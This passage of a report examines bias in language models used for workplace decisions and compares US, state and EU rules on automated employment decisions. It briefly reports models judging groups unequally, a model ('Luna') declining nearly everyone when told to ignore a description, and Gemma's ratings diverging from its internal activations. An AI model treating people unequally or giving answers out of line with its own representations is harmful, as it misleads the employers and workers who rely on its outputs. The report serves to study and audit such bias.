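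Models judged the whistleblowing doctor more kindly than people did. Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher and his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower, and four Claude models leaned the same way on both. Wu and Shi also used Gemma's internal activations to estimate how strongly it represented each motive. Gemma's ratings for duty and concern for others were clearly higher than those estimates, so a generous rating may partly reflect how the model has learned to answer.

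The study compares models with people and can't show whether models are equally generous to every group of whistleblowers. Wu and Shi varied the persona the model adopted as a judge and how the doctor disclosed the fraud, but the doctor was always the same man. The scenario also presents the fraud as fact, so the model never had to decide whether to believe him.

In a similar scenario about an insurance employee, Gemma's answers almost never suggested that he wanted to harm his colleagues. After the researchers added a sentence giving him a grudge, 55% to 93% of the answers did. This is worrying for real complaints, because people accused of misconduct often claim that the complainant has a grudge. If they or their managers make this claim more readily about some groups, a model summarising the file could repeat the suspicion even if the model itself is unbiased. An experiment could test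 this by using the same complaint under different complainants' names, with and without the accusation of a grudge.

Fraud checks have done serious harm even without language models. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had considered whether applicants were Dutch nationals when selecting childcare benefit claims for extra checks. That system scored database records, but a language model that reads expense claims, emails or explanations for missing receipts could also be influenced by a person's wording. There seems to be no published test of whether such a model flags the same explanation more often when the writer uses African American English.

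The evidence is better for access to money, though it comes from lending to the public. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave models loan applications based on real US mortgage data and changed the stated race. In the main experiment, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Telling the models to be unbiased removed nearly all of that gap. In the urn game, by contrast, telling Luna to ignore the description made it decline nearly everyone more often.

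Deciding who gets a company card, approves payments or sees confidential files is similar to lending, because the employer takes a risk based on how it expects someone to behave. Researchers appear not to have tested whether language models make these decisions differently for different groups of employees.

### What US federal law would catch

Disparate impact law is well suited to automated scoring, because a plaintiff doesn't need to prove intent or explain how a model learned a bias. If the plaintiff shows that the tool caused the disparity, the employer must justify using it as necessary for the job. But the federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, supported Mobley in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency cited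 guidance on AI that it later deleted. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the EEOC then instructed its staff to close pending complaints of this kind by the end of September.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991. Lin's 2026 rulings show that private plaintiffs can still use the theory. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted in 2025 that private lawsuits and state agencies would take over from federal agencies. Losing federal enforcement still matters, because the EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, while an applicant usually doesn't know that a score exists.

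In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, challenged that secrecy by suing Eightfold in California under consumer-reporting laws, including the one that governs credit checks. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for each applicant's likelihood of success. If these scores count as consumer reports, applicants have a right to know about them, see them and correct mistakes. Eightfold denies wrongdoing.

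*Kistler v. Eightfold* makes no claim of discrimination, and a single applicant's score wouldn't reveal a gap between groups. But the case asserts a right that would let applicants read their own reports, and an applicant who did so might notice that the software had overlooked a qualification. An average over thousands of applicants would hide that error.

### State and European rules

Some newer rules apply specifically to automated decisions at work. These are the main ones, with the dates from which they apply:

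| Rule | Date | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | Yearly bias audit of hiring and promotion tools |
| California civil rights rules | October 2025 | No discriminatory automated decisions; records kept for four years |
| Illinois HB 3773 | January 2026 | No AI with discriminatory effects in hiring, discipline or dismissal; notice to workers |
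| Connecticut SB 5 | October 2026 | No use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim |
| California privacy rules | January 2027 | Notice and access to information when a system largely replaces human decisions |
| EU AI Act, duties for employment systems | December 2027 | Risk management, data checks, logs and human oversight |

New York's law comes closest to requiring the calculation in the worked example. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer or employment agency that uses the tool must publish a summary of the results. But the law sets no failing ratio, and the audit leaves out age and disability. An employer could therefore comply without checking for the age and disability discrimination that Mobley alleges. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 a day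 for each violation. Few employers have had reason to expect a fine, however. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

The Illinois and California civil rights rules are broader, covering decisions such as promotion and dismissal as well as hiring. They ban discriminatory results but don't require employers to measure them regularly, so someone has to suspect a problem first. California's record-keeping rule would then help, provided the records include the model's inputs and outputs as well as the final decision. Connecticut's rule prevents employers from blaming the software, which helps workers who already have evidence of discrimination but doesn't help them find it.

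The EU rules would probably preserve the most evidence. The AI Act classifies systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Providers will have to examine training data for likely biases, which none of the US rules in the table clearly requires. They would still struggle to trace a low score to a particular sentence in a huge corpus.

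Europe's data protection law has also restricted decisions based solely on automated processing since 2018. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If courts apply the same reasoning to hiring, an employer couldn't avoid the rule by having a recruiter approve every grade without thinking. The experiments on reviewers suggest that recruiters could often approve grades this way.

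Ignored reports would go undetected under most of these rules. Calculating an impact ratio requires a selection, such as for an interview or a promotion, and a witness in an investigation isn't selected for anything. If a model leaves one employee's account out of a summary, there may be no score to audit and no decision about that employee to appeal. The four-year records or the EU logs might show the omission, but only to someone who compared the summary with the original statements.

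An employer could run that comparison before using such a tool. It would put the same witness statement into a case file under different names, dialects and job titles, have the model summarise each version many times, and count how often the summaries leave out the witness's main facts or call the statement unverified. An investigator may disregard the witness in either case.
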